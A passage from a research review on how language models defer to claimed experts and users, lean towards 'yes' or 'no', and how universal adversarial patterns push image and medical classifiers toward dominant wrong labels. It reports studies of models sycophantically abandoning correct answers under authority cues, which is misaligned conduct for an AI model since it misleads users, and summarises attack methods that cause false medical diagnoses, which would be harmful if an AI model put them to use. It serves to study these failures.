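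| Social framing that endorses no answer | under 1% |

At the two levels of certainty between "very unsure" and "very sure", users flipped 24% and 34% of answers.

In the last row's prompts, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, or offered a reward, but didn't endorse an answer. There were only two options, so if status or money alone had unsettled a model, it would have switched to the false one. This almost never happened, so the error follows the endorsed answer. But the experiment only included endorsements of false answers, so it can't show whether endorsing a true answer would influence a model as strongly.

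Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, also tested endorsements of correct answers. They told four models how a group of experts, friends or other AI models had answered a yes/no question, and made the group right half the time. The expert label made the models more likely to follow the group, whether it was right or wrong. On reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when nine experts backed it and 16.0% when nine AI models did. They were already wrong 10–12% of the time without advice, so the experts added about 25 percentage points and the AI models about 5. Friends had about as much influence as AI models. When one expert and one AI model disagreed, the models seldom changed their answers, but 81–95% of the changes were to the expert's answer. When a friend and an AI model disagreed, only 28–40% of the changes were to the friend's answer.

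Experts were the most persuasive source in both experiments, but the ranking of the other sources differed. A random person was almost as persuasive as an expert in De Marez and colleagues' test, while friends were far less persuasive than experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) had eight models answer trivia questions in their own words, then added a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note flipped 45–88% of correct answers in every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro. In most models, it had more effect than a user who claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer.

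Kumar and Chopra conclude that deference to sources and agreement with users need separate tests. They identified a pattern of internal activity for each and removed one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* seems to contradict this by concluding that both behaviours belong to a single tendency to update on whatever is in the prompt, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. Kumar and Chopra's two patterns are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90–0.99, so the separate effects must come from the small part in which they differ. In the other study, about a third of the 1,000 weights that mattered most for sycophancy also appeared in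 a list built only from deference to reliable sources. For comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours share much of their underlying mechanism but not all of it.

### Size and instruction tuning

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, meaning all the training that follows the base model, on just 87 questions. The median truth margin grew by 10.75, and the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. Yet endorsements moved the tuned models further towards the false answer than the untuned ones, by a median of 2.67, mainly because all the tuned models' preferences were on a larger scale. Relative to that scale, the researchers found no reliable difference in how far endorsements moved the two groups. Tuning therefore protected the models by making their answers firmer, as in Yao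 and colleagues' tests with claims in the prompt.

The margin also grows with model size. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the median margin grew by 2.88 among untuned models and by 7.68 among tuned ones. The push grew slightly, by 0.85, among untuned models and shrank by 1.44 among tuned ones.

Tuning raised the flip rate under the most damaging framing in only six of the 23 pairs, five of which had 4 billion parameters or fewer. De Marez and colleagues also suggest that training models to be less overconfident could make them easier to mislead without reducing their ordinary accuracy, because it would narrow the truth margin. Nobody has yet shown that this happens.

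### Grading the endorser's expertise

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, replaced the single expert with four ranks. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine, each followed by one line stating which answer a certain person favoured. The person was right in half of these prompts and wrong in the other half. The clearest gradient came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions, where its accuracy without a hint was 54.3%:

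| Endorser | Accuracy change, right answer endorsed | Accuracy change, wrong answer endorsed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | −10.8 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | 20.9 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | 73.7 |

The difference between the two changes in accuracy is the best measure of the endorsement's influence, because it cancels the effect of having a hint at all. Mammen and colleagues describe the first-year student's effect as near zero, but in their figures accuracy fell more when the student was right than when the student was wrong. The student's endorsement seems to have made the model slightly less likely to choose the endorsed answer.

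A physician's endorsement strongly influenced the model whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. Endorsing the correct answer produced 83% of the possible improvement, and endorsing a wrong answer produced 66% of the possible decline. As with Compliance Asymmetry, this difference may only mean that the model held its wrong answers less firmly than its correct ones.

Most of the other models also followed higher ranks more, but some results are odd. Qwen-2.5-14B gained 18.1 points on the same exam when a first-year student endorsed the wrong answer and only 6.2 when the student endorsed the right one. Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models were about as susceptible as others "despite their extended chain-of-thought processes". Their method can't support this, because they read each answer from the model's probabilities for the option letters, which gave the reasoning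 models no chance to reason first.

### Whether expert dissent fixes errors or creates them

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested how labelling an assistant as an expert changes the effect of its disagreement on a model. Five models answered 1,989 yes/no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the question. The models then reconsidered after reading that another assistant had given the opposite answer, without any reasons. The other assistant was anonymous in one version and described as a specialist in the subject in the other.

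| Model | First accuracy | Right answers reversed, anonymous → expert | Wrong answers reversed, anonymous → expert | Effect of the label on accuracy | Total accuracy change with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 10.0% → 16.9% | 21.6% → 28.2% | −5.2 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 22.0% → 23.3% | 16.1% → 26.1% | +0.3 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 12.6% → 10.2% | 20.2% → 22.6% | +2.4 | −6.8 |
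| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 10.1% → 15.5% | 57.7% → 62.0% | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 8.0% → 11.4% | 48.8% → 65.6% | −0.9 | −1.9 |

Whether the extra revisions fix errors or create them depends on the model. The expert label made GPT-4o-mini and Llama clearly less accurate. It mostly added corrections for Claude Sonnet 4, but that model had so few wrong answers to correct that its accuracy barely changed. Its large total loss of accuracy comes from being contradicted at all, with or without the label. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when an expert disagreed with it than when an anonymous dissenter did, perhaps because the mention of an expert prompted it to reread the excerpt, as Tang and Lin suggest.

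Every model lost accuracy overall because none was selective enough about which answers it reversed. GPT-4o-mini was 87% accurate, so to break even it needed to reverse wrong answers 6.7 times as readily as right ones, but it reversed them only 1.7 times as readily. Four newer models were tested on a smaller set of questions. Of these, GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy when an expert disagreed. Only Claude Opus 4.8 beat its break-even ratio, but that result rests on four corrections and three new errors.

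In the main test, the two prompts also differed in their filler sentences. In a stricter comparison, Tang and Lin removed the filler and gave both assistants the same two-sentence argument, so only the description of the source differed. The expert label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models. In the four newer models, the average increase was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.3.

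### Labels on answers that an AI judges

When an AI judge compares two answers, either one can carry an authority cue. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two texts labelled with supposed sources, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first text 62% of the time when it was labelled "human expert" and the second "unknown source", but 44% of the time after the swap, a difference of 18 points. Swapping "human" and "unknown" made a difference of 7 points.

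Marioriyad and colleagues rank the labels as expert, human, AI and unknown, from most to least favoured. The order of the last three held for both judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, and for both explanations and short stories. Some of the differences are only three to five points on 100 pairs, which could be chance, but swapping "human" and "AI" on stories made a difference of 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. The expert label's place at the top is less certain, because the researchers tested it only with GPT-4o on explanations and never directly against "human".

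None of the judges' written justifications mentioned a label, so reading them would not reveal the bias. The effect also extends beyond authority. Labels dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950 made a 30-point difference for GPT-4o on the same explanations. A respected author's name on a code change is a similar label.

### Neutral style and hedged truths

Writing like an expert is different from being labelled as one. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents check claims against search results that included misleading passages. Passages in a neutral news style led to wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a professor's formal style with citations and statistics and 36.9% for an informal rumour. News style was the most misleading for every agent. Zhan and colleagues suspect that training has taught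 models to distrust openly persuasive text.

This result limits the claim that models always defer to authority, but it doesn't contradict the experiments with labels, because the passage was only written in a professor's style and no line told the agents that an expert endorsed it. Still, style and label are partly linked inside a model. Mammen and colleagues derived an internal "expertise" pattern purely from differences in writing style, and subtracting it made models less likely to follow wrong answers labelled as a physician's.

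Zhan and colleagues also compared hedged wording ("results suggest") with confident wording ("results prove") for otherwise identical claims. The agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident, which the researchers call a punishment of honesty. Wording made little difference for false claims, where the error rate was 43.1% with hedged wording and 45.7% with confident wording.

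The evidence is thin. The percentages imply about 15 true claims per agent and wording, with roughly ten rejections in total when the claims were hedged, compared with five when they were not. The whole increase comes from Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, which each went from one rejection to four. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected slightly fewer true claims when they were hedged. DeepSeek-V3 also accepted fewer false claims when they were hedged (26.7% against 46.7%), so hedging may have made it more likely to reject any claim.

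Giving a hedged claim less weight can be reasonable, because careful writers hedge when their evidence is weaker. The models in De Marez and colleagues' experiment also followed unsure users less than sure ones. Discounting a hedged claim is a mistake when the hedge reflects a field's writing conventions rather than how likely the claim is to be true.

### When deference is reasonable

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is right. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a baseless claim can happen to be true.

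Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much support an expert provides. Suppose a model gives its answer to a yes/no question a probability p of being right. An expert who is right on a share r of such questions, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, disagrees. The odds on the model's answer become:

p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

When an expert disagrees, the model should switch answers only if the expert's reliability, r, is greater than the model's confidence in its own answer, p, because otherwise the odds on its own answer don't fall below even. A model that is 90% sure should drop to 69% if the expert is 80% reliable, and to 32% if the expert is 95% reliable. In De Marez and colleagues' terms, the margin is log(p/(1 − p)) and the right size for the push is log(r/(1 − r)). Deference is blind if the push stays the same whatever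 the model knows about r.

Models do take some account of a source's reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, four frontier models followed a source more often as its stated record improved. They also followed a user's false belief about equally often whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that they were weighing the claim more than trying to please. But they can respond to reliability crudely. When Tang and Lin added "but they may be wrong", which is true of every expert, to an expert's description, Claude Sonnet 4's reversals fell from 7.8% to 1.4%, well below the 7.4% for an anonymous dissenter.

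Most of these experiments can't separate reasonable deference from blind deference, because their experts were not worth following. De Marez and colleagues' experts were always wrong, and Bajaj and Tiganj's were right half the time. Tang and Lin's dissenter always contradicted the model, whether or not the model was right, so the dissent gave no information about the correct answer. The models could not detect any of this, and a person told that a specialist disagreed might also have deferred.

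A better test would use sources that are right as often as their descriptions state, some more reliable than the model and some less. It would record the model's confidence before the endorsement and keep the claim and any argument identical across sources. It could score the results as *BASIL* (2025) does, by comparing the change in a model's stated probabilities after new evidence with the change Bayes' rule implies. That calculation starts from the model's own estimates, so a model that wrongly believed experts to be infallible could still score well. The test therefore also needs the sources' true accuracy.

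The results should cover right and wrong endorsements separately, because a model that adopts few suggestions may also be rejecting right ones. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from sources described as trustworthy, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. Half of the suggestions were right, so Opus accepted at most 54% of the right ones from trustworthy sources, and Sonnet accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

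Attempts to reduce deference need the same check. Kumar and Chopra cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong answers labeled "verified" from 42.7% to 5.2% by removing an internal authority pattern, but they did not test whether the model could still benefit from correct sources.

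## Models that lean towards yes or no

A model can err in one direction even when nobody has pushed it. Label bias acts like a constant added to one option's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its log-odds of "yes" are above zero, and a bias towards "no" subtracts 1 from them in every case:

| Case | Log-odds from the evidence | P(yes) from the evidence | Log-odds with the bias | P(yes) with the bias | Answer |
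|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for yes | 3 | 95% | 2 | 88% | stays yes |
| Weak evidence for yes | 0.5 | 62% | −0.5 | 38% | changes to no |
| Clear evidence for no | −2 | 12% | −3 | 5% | stays no |

A constant bias towards "no" is a criterion shift, because it changes the model's answer only in close cases. It causes an error when the right answer is "yes" and corrects one when the right answer is "no". The same bias does more damage on hard tasks, because more of their cases are close.

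### Legal questions and probability words

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this effect and tests whether language models share it. Five models answered 37,975 question variants from nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. These are the English results, as shares of each model's answers:

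| Model | Negative option, neutral question | "No", plain yes/no question | "No" to "do you agree?" | "No" to "do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral-24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 43% |

In English, every model gave the negative answer more often when the choice became a yes/no question. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement, whereas people lean towards agreeing. The other languages showed no clear pattern. In German, for example, the same change more than tripled Mistral's negative answers and cut GPT-4o's by 24%.

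The neutral baseline may exaggerate the English effect. In that baseline, the option that later became "yes" always came first, so a preference for the first option would have made negative answers unusually rare.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that some models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". They gave 29 models 14,320 prompts about what follows from words such as "probably" and "must". If someone is probably coming to a party, it follows that they might come, but not that they certainly will. The researchers turned off written reasoning where they could, and measured each model's lean as its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" minus its accuracy on those whose correct answer was "no".

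Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Qwen3-0.6B got 94% of the questions right when the correct answer was "yes" and 10% when it was "no", while the smallest Gemma 4 model got 23% and 90%. Even within the Qwen3 family, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters leaned towards "yes", and those with 4, 14 and 32 billion leaned towards "no". Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on both kinds of question.

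Seven of those nine leaned towards "no", but this probably isn't label bias in most of them. Half of the "yes" score came from negated questions about invalid inferences, which these models found hard. On questions without negation, only the two gpt-oss models among the nine still leaned towards "no" by more than two percentage points.

### Agreeing with a person and preferring a word

A model may answer "yes" because it is biased towards the word, because it tends to endorse statements, or because it is following the user's opinion (sycophancy). Changing the question can separate these causes. A model biased towards the word answers "yes" to both "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?", whereas a model that tends to endorse statements answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A sycophantic model answers "no" when the user thinks the answer is no.

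Braun uses the "disagree" questions to argue that the models prefer the word "no" to "yes". Four of the five models answered "no" to these questions more often than they chose the negative option in the neutral version. But answering "no" to a "disagree" question endorses the statement, while the negative option in the neutral version rejects it, so the comparison is between opposite verdicts.

Pooling the "agree" and "disagree" questions gives a fairer check, because a model with consistent verdicts and no preference for "yes" or "no" would answer "no" to exactly half of them. GPT-4o answered "no" to 51%, but the other four models did so for only 35–40%, which suggests a lean towards "yes". The extra negative answers in English therefore look more like a tendency to reject statements than a preference for the word "no", although some models may have misread "disagree".

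Hasan and colleagues report another case where a "yes" is easy to misinterpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 24% of questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that". When the wording changed to "not correct" or "not valid", it answered "yes" to 85% of the same questions, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. But in conversation, people often answer "Is it not correct that…?" with "yes" to mean "yes, it is correct". If Sonnet took the questions that way, 82.5% of its answers were right, and the jump in "yes" answers shows neither label bias nor undue agreement.

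### False statements about images

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have often accepted false descriptions. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, gave models images paired with plainly false statements, such as one placing a couch above a teddy bear, and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE". LLaVA-1.5 accepted 78% of the statements and Qwen-VL-chat 75%. CLIP and SigLIP, which match images to captions, erred on only 12% and 8%. But they picked the better-matching caption instead of answering "TRUE" or "FALSE", so a preference for "TRUE" could not affect their results.

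Thube blames training that rewards agreeableness. The experiment doesn't test this, since no user expressed an opinion and the models weren't compared with their versions from before that training. Poor sensitivity also contributed. When a statement's relation was reversed, for example from "left" to "right", LLaVA-1.5 changed its verdict only 1.2% of the time.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured LLaVA-1.5's lean on benchmarks that pair nearly identical questions or images with opposite answers. On Winoground, where captions differ only in word order, it answered "yes" 95% of the time, although "yes" was right for half of the prompts. On MME, which mostly tests broader recognition, it answered "yes" 42% of the time, and "yes" was again right for half. The lean towards "yes" therefore varies by task and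 is strongest where the distinctions are fine.

Chan and colleagues attribute the lean to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from different parts of its input. In LLaVA-1.5's last eight layers, they moved all the attention on the material before the image, such as standing instructions, to the image and the question. On Winoground, the share of "yes" answers fell to 75% and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.9%. On MME, the share of "yes" answers fell to 29% and accuracy dropped from 79.0% to 72.8%.

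They suggest that the change gives the model better access to fine detail, but the figures fit a simple shift of criterion better. The reported accuracies and "yes" rates imply that d' changed by less than 0.15 on five of the six benchmarks and fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 on Winoground. The change made "no" more likely on all six, which improved accuracy where the model had been saying "yes" too often.

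Newer models still lean towards one answer, though not always "yes". *VaPR* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL answer "yes" too often on another paired benchmark. Preference training reduced this excess but left the models leaning towards "no", so it may have raised their threshold for answering "yes" too far.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tested four more recent models on images where the text alone suggested a wrong answer. In one image, women play soccer while men play volleyball, and the model must say whether the women are playing volleyball. When the image failed to correct a model's initial wrong guess, the model rejected such false relations only 16–30% of the time. When the image corrected the guess, the model still rejected them only 53–61% of the time, compared with 89–98% for confirming true relations.

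The broadest check on current open models used wildlife photographs. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, asked 18 models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 versions, whether two photographs showed the same animal. Seventeen leaned towards "yes", and the lean grew as the pairs became harder. A constant push towards "yes" would have this effect if harder pairs gave the models weaker evidence. But the hardest pairs showed different animals that looked alike, so the resemblance could also have produced some of the extra "yes" answers.

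On a different task, some leading commercial models lean towards yes and others towards no. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 19 models label portraits "real" or "AI". With "AI" as the yes answer, the criterion ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which called 68% of real photographs AI, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which detected only 9% of the portraits made by ChatGPT. People in every age group had criteria near zero.

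Claude Fable 5 leaned towards calling portraits AI despite its high sensitivity (d'). Its d' was 3.41, against about 2.4 for people in their twenties, and it identified all 132 AI portraits. But it also called 23% of the real photographs AI, so its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, no better than that group's. With the same d' and a neutral criterion, its balanced accuracy would have been about 96%, although d' is hard to estimate when the detection rate is perfect.

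### Correction by a content-free input

If label bias is a constant, a developer can estimate it by giving the model a case that contains no evidence. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced this method, called contextual calibration, for prompts that contain a few worked examples:

1. Keep the instructions and examples, but replace the case to be judged with "N/A".
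2. Record the probability that the model gives each answer.
3. Repeat with an empty input and with a placeholder for a hidden word, then average the three results.
4. Divide the model's probabilities for each real case by these averages, and rescale them to add up to 100%.

The model in the opening example has a bias of −1, so it gives "yes" a probability of 27% and "no" 73% when the input contains no evidence. In the close case, it gives "yes" 38% and "no" 62%. Dividing 38 by 27 and 62 by 73 gives about 1.40 and 0.85, which rescale to 62% for "yes" and 38% for "no", so the answer returns to "yes", which the evidence supports. The developer has to repeat the measurement for every prompt, because the bias changes with the choice, order and format of the examples.

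It is hard to find an input that has no content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two texts match, and the model leans towards answering yes. The correction then subtracts a bias that real cases don't have. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the task's own texts, but *Batch Calibration* found that this failed on the same task.

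Even a perfect estimate of the constant would only move the criterion. It could not help LLaVA-1.5 distinguish "left" from "right" or remove a bias that varies from case to case, such as a tendency to say that people on a beach are playing volleyball.

### Post-training and stated base rates

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined how post-training changes a model's sensitivity and criterion. Six open base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two well, with a median d' of 1.35 even on short chat messages. The models' own answers often had a d' near or below zero. A negative d' means that the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, an error that correcting for label bias cannot fix.

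Post-training lowered the answers' d' by 0.34 on average, but it fixed several base models' poor answers on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Japan."

Laubrock then tried to shift the criterion by telling the models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. In many comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so its criterion had no room to shift. In the 14 comparisons where there was room, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity did so in only three. The order of the answer options also mainly affected the criterion. For the base version of OLMo 2, reversing the order changed the share of chat messages labelled "AI" from 89% to 0%.

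The stated share of AI texts is a base rate, so it is possible to calculate how much it should matter. Raising the share from 20% to 80% raises the odds that a text is AI-written from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal observer would therefore add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds for every text.

The base models added only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models added too much, between 3.67 and 10.93. The largest shift multiplied the odds by about 56,000 instead of 16. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, added 1.21, about as much as its base model.

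When the sentence named the human share first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61, which was still twice the benchmark. Post-trained models generally give more extreme log-odds, as De Marez and colleagues found for endorsements. The base rate's influence still grew after post-training in five of the six families when measured relative to how much each model's log-odds varied between texts of the same kind. With the human share named first, this relative influence grew in Gemma 3 4B but not in OLMo 2, so part of the apparent overuse reflects the larger scale of the post-trained models' log-odds.

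## Image classifiers and lie detectors under attack and on unfamiliar inputs

Label bias in a language model acts like a constant added to one answer's score. An attacker can create a similar bias in an image classifier (a neural network that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) by adding the same faint pattern to every picture.

### One pattern for any image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for a single, nearly invisible pattern that would change a network's label on most photographs. Their method goes through a sample of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a photograph's label, the method adds just enough to change it, then trims the pattern to keep it faint. With pixel changes limited to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the patterns changed 78–94% of the labels on new photographs,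 depending on the network.

The method does not favour any particular wrong label. But the researchers recorded which label the network GoogLeNet gave to most images of each class, and found that many classes shared the same few "dominant labels". They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, but they did not test this.

They tested a geometric explanation for why a single pattern can change the labels of many images. Each image has a shortest route to the nearest boundary where its label changes. If the directions of these routes were unrelated from one image to the next, no single pattern would do much better than random noise. In one network, however, random noise changed 10% of labels and a universal pattern of the same size changed 85%. The shortest routes lay mostly within a small set of shared directions, and noise restricted to the 100 main ones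 changed 38% of labels.

Shared directions explain why one pattern can push many images across a boundary, but not why those images should end up with the same label. A linear classifier with two labels shows how this can happen. Suppose it answers "positive" when w·x + b is above zero, where x is the image and w and b are fixed. Adding a pattern v changes every image's score by the same amount, w·v, so the attack only shifts the criterion. It moves images of one label across the boundary and pushes the others further from it. With equal numbers of each, it can change at most half the labels, all in the same direction. Deep networks are not linear, and one pattern can affect different images differently, but an attack with no target label can still produce one-sided errors.

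Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, searched directly for patterns that override the image. The network VGG19 labelled one such pattern "common iguana" when shown it alone, and gave the same label to 93% of the photographs that carried it. Three other networks gave the pattern's label to 78–84% of photographs. In VGG19's deeper layers, internal activity resembled the photograph less and the pattern more. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports a related finding, that patterns aimed at a chosen label made networks' internal activity more certain at earlier layers.

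The dominant label depends partly on the network. When Ye and colleagues built the patterns from a different collection of photographs, two networks kept the same dominant label and the other two switched, one from "sock" to "church".

### Which diagnoses absorb the errors

In medical imaging, the dominant label determines whether an attack causes false alarms or false clearances. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, attacked seven types of network using full access to their internal workings. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, attacked three of the same types using only their outputs. Neither of these attacks had a target diagnosis. On chest X-rays, half of them normal and half showing pneumonia, most images ended up with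 these labels:

| Network | Full access, limit on overall change | Full access, limit on change per pixel | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | pneumonia | normal | pneumonia |
| VGG19 | normal | normal | not tested |
| Inception V3 | labels swapped | labels swapped | pneumonia |

With full access, the attacks changed about 50% of the labels in the two VGG networks, the most that a one-way shift can achieve on a balanced set. They changed about 80% in Inception V3, so many normal X-rays must have become "pneumonia" and many pneumonia X-rays must have become "normal". Moving the cut-off could not cause changes in both directions. In VGG16, changing how the attacker measured the pattern's size turned false alarms into missed pneumonia, so the direction of the errors can depend on a technical detail of the attack.

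The mix of images also affects which wrong labels an attack produces. The full-access attack made Inception V3 classify most skin photographs as one of two uncommon diagnoses. Hirano and colleagues point out that the search maximises the number of changed labels, which favours rare ones. Only 39 of the 3,015 test images showed dermatofibroma, a benign growth, so labelling everything dermatofibroma would change nearly 99% of correct labels, compared with only 33% for labelling everything an ordinary mole. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because dominant labels also appeared in the balanced sets of chest X-rays and retina scans.

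*Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) reports an extreme case. Untargeted patterns made two networks label nearly every chest X-ray as COVID-19, although only 152 of the 13,569 training images showed the disease. The search method again favoured the rarest label, but the networks were also biased towards it. Doubling the strength of random noise, which is not designed to produce any particular label, raised the share of test X-rays labelled COVID-19 from 12.1% to 25.1% in one network and from 16.9% to 32.5% in the other.

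In the same study, faint patterns aimed at a chosen label made the smaller network classify about 80% of normal and pneumonia X-rays as COVID-19, but almost no COVID-19 X-rays as anything else. With patterns twice as strong, nearly every attack succeeded whichever label it targeted, which hid the bias toward COVID-19.

Koga and Takemoto also found it easier to cause a false diagnosis of disease than to hide disease. Their attacks aimed at the most serious diagnosis in each task succeeded on 60–95% of images. On retina scans, attacks aimed at "normal" did no better than random noise against any of the three networks. On chest X-rays, attacks aimed at "normal" succeeded about 95% of the time against VGG16 but did no better than random noise against ResNet50. Attackers with full access succeeded in both directions on chest X-rays, at rates of 92–98%.

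Defences can change whether the remaining errors are mostly false alarms or false clearances. When Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto trained Inception V3 further on attacked chest X-rays, a new attack changed 46.7% of labels instead of 81.7%, but the model now labelled most images "normal", so the remaining errors were mostly missed pneumonia. On retina scans, the same defence cut the share of changed labels from 70.2% to 13.1%. About 40% of healthy scans were still diagnosed as diseased, and these false alarms made up roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors.

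Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, designed a pattern to scramble a network's internal description of microscope images, without regard to the label. Accuracy on nine tissue types fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, and the network's probabilities spread across the wrong types in a way that varied between networks. This is only weak evidence against a universal rule that errors collect in one class, because a type with a slightly higher probability than the others on every image would still be the predicted label every time. Counts of the predicted labels would show whether this happened.

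### Which classes lose their images

A dominant label is the one that misclassified images tend to receive. Classes can also differ in how often their own images are misclassified, which researchers call class-wise weakness. With only two labels, both terms describe the same errors, since every misclassified "pneumonia" image is labelled "normal". With many labels, an attack may cause most of a class's images to be misclassified while few images from other classes are mistaken for that class.

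*GF-Score* (2026) compares how well each class withstands small changes to its images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 networks and "automobile" was the strongest in 10. On the much larger ImageNet, "cattail" was the strongest in all five networks. This agreement across networks suggests that much of the weakness comes from the classes themselves.

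*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) explains the cat's position by the classes nearest to it. In a network's internal representation, cats lie close to dogs, birds and deer, and far from cars and trucks. When an attacker will accept any wrong label, a similar class is easiest to reach, so similar classes are more readily mistaken for each other. The usual defence, training on attacked images, minimises the average loss across those images and can leave the weakest class much less robust than the others.

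### Drift to the best constant guess

Unfamiliar inputs can also produce one-sided errors without an attack. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs or sketches of familiar objects. The predictions tended to move towards a fixed output close to the best constant guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if used for every input.

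For a classifier trained with log loss, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Suppose a share π of the training cases is positive and the model always gives "positive" the probability q. Its average loss is:

L(q) = −π ln q − (1 − π) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −π/q + (1 − π)/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below π and positive when q is above π, so the loss is lowest at q = π. With 5% positives, always answering 0.05 gives an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for always answering 0.5. With more labels, the same reasoning shows that the loss is lowest when the probability given to each label equals its training frequency.

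Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a weakening signal inside the network. Training tunes each layer to respond to a limited set of directions in its input. Unfamiliar inputs fit those directions less well, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which add up to roughly the best constant guess.

An invented example shows why this matters for a screening system. One model learned from data with 5% positives and another from balanced data. In both, a typical positive case starts with a probability of 95%. The default log-odds are −2.94 for the first model and 0 for the second, and the signal from the input moves them up or down. As that signal shrinks, the probabilities of "positive" become:

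| Signal left | 5% model, positive case | 5% model, negative case | Balanced model, positive case | Balanced model, negative case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
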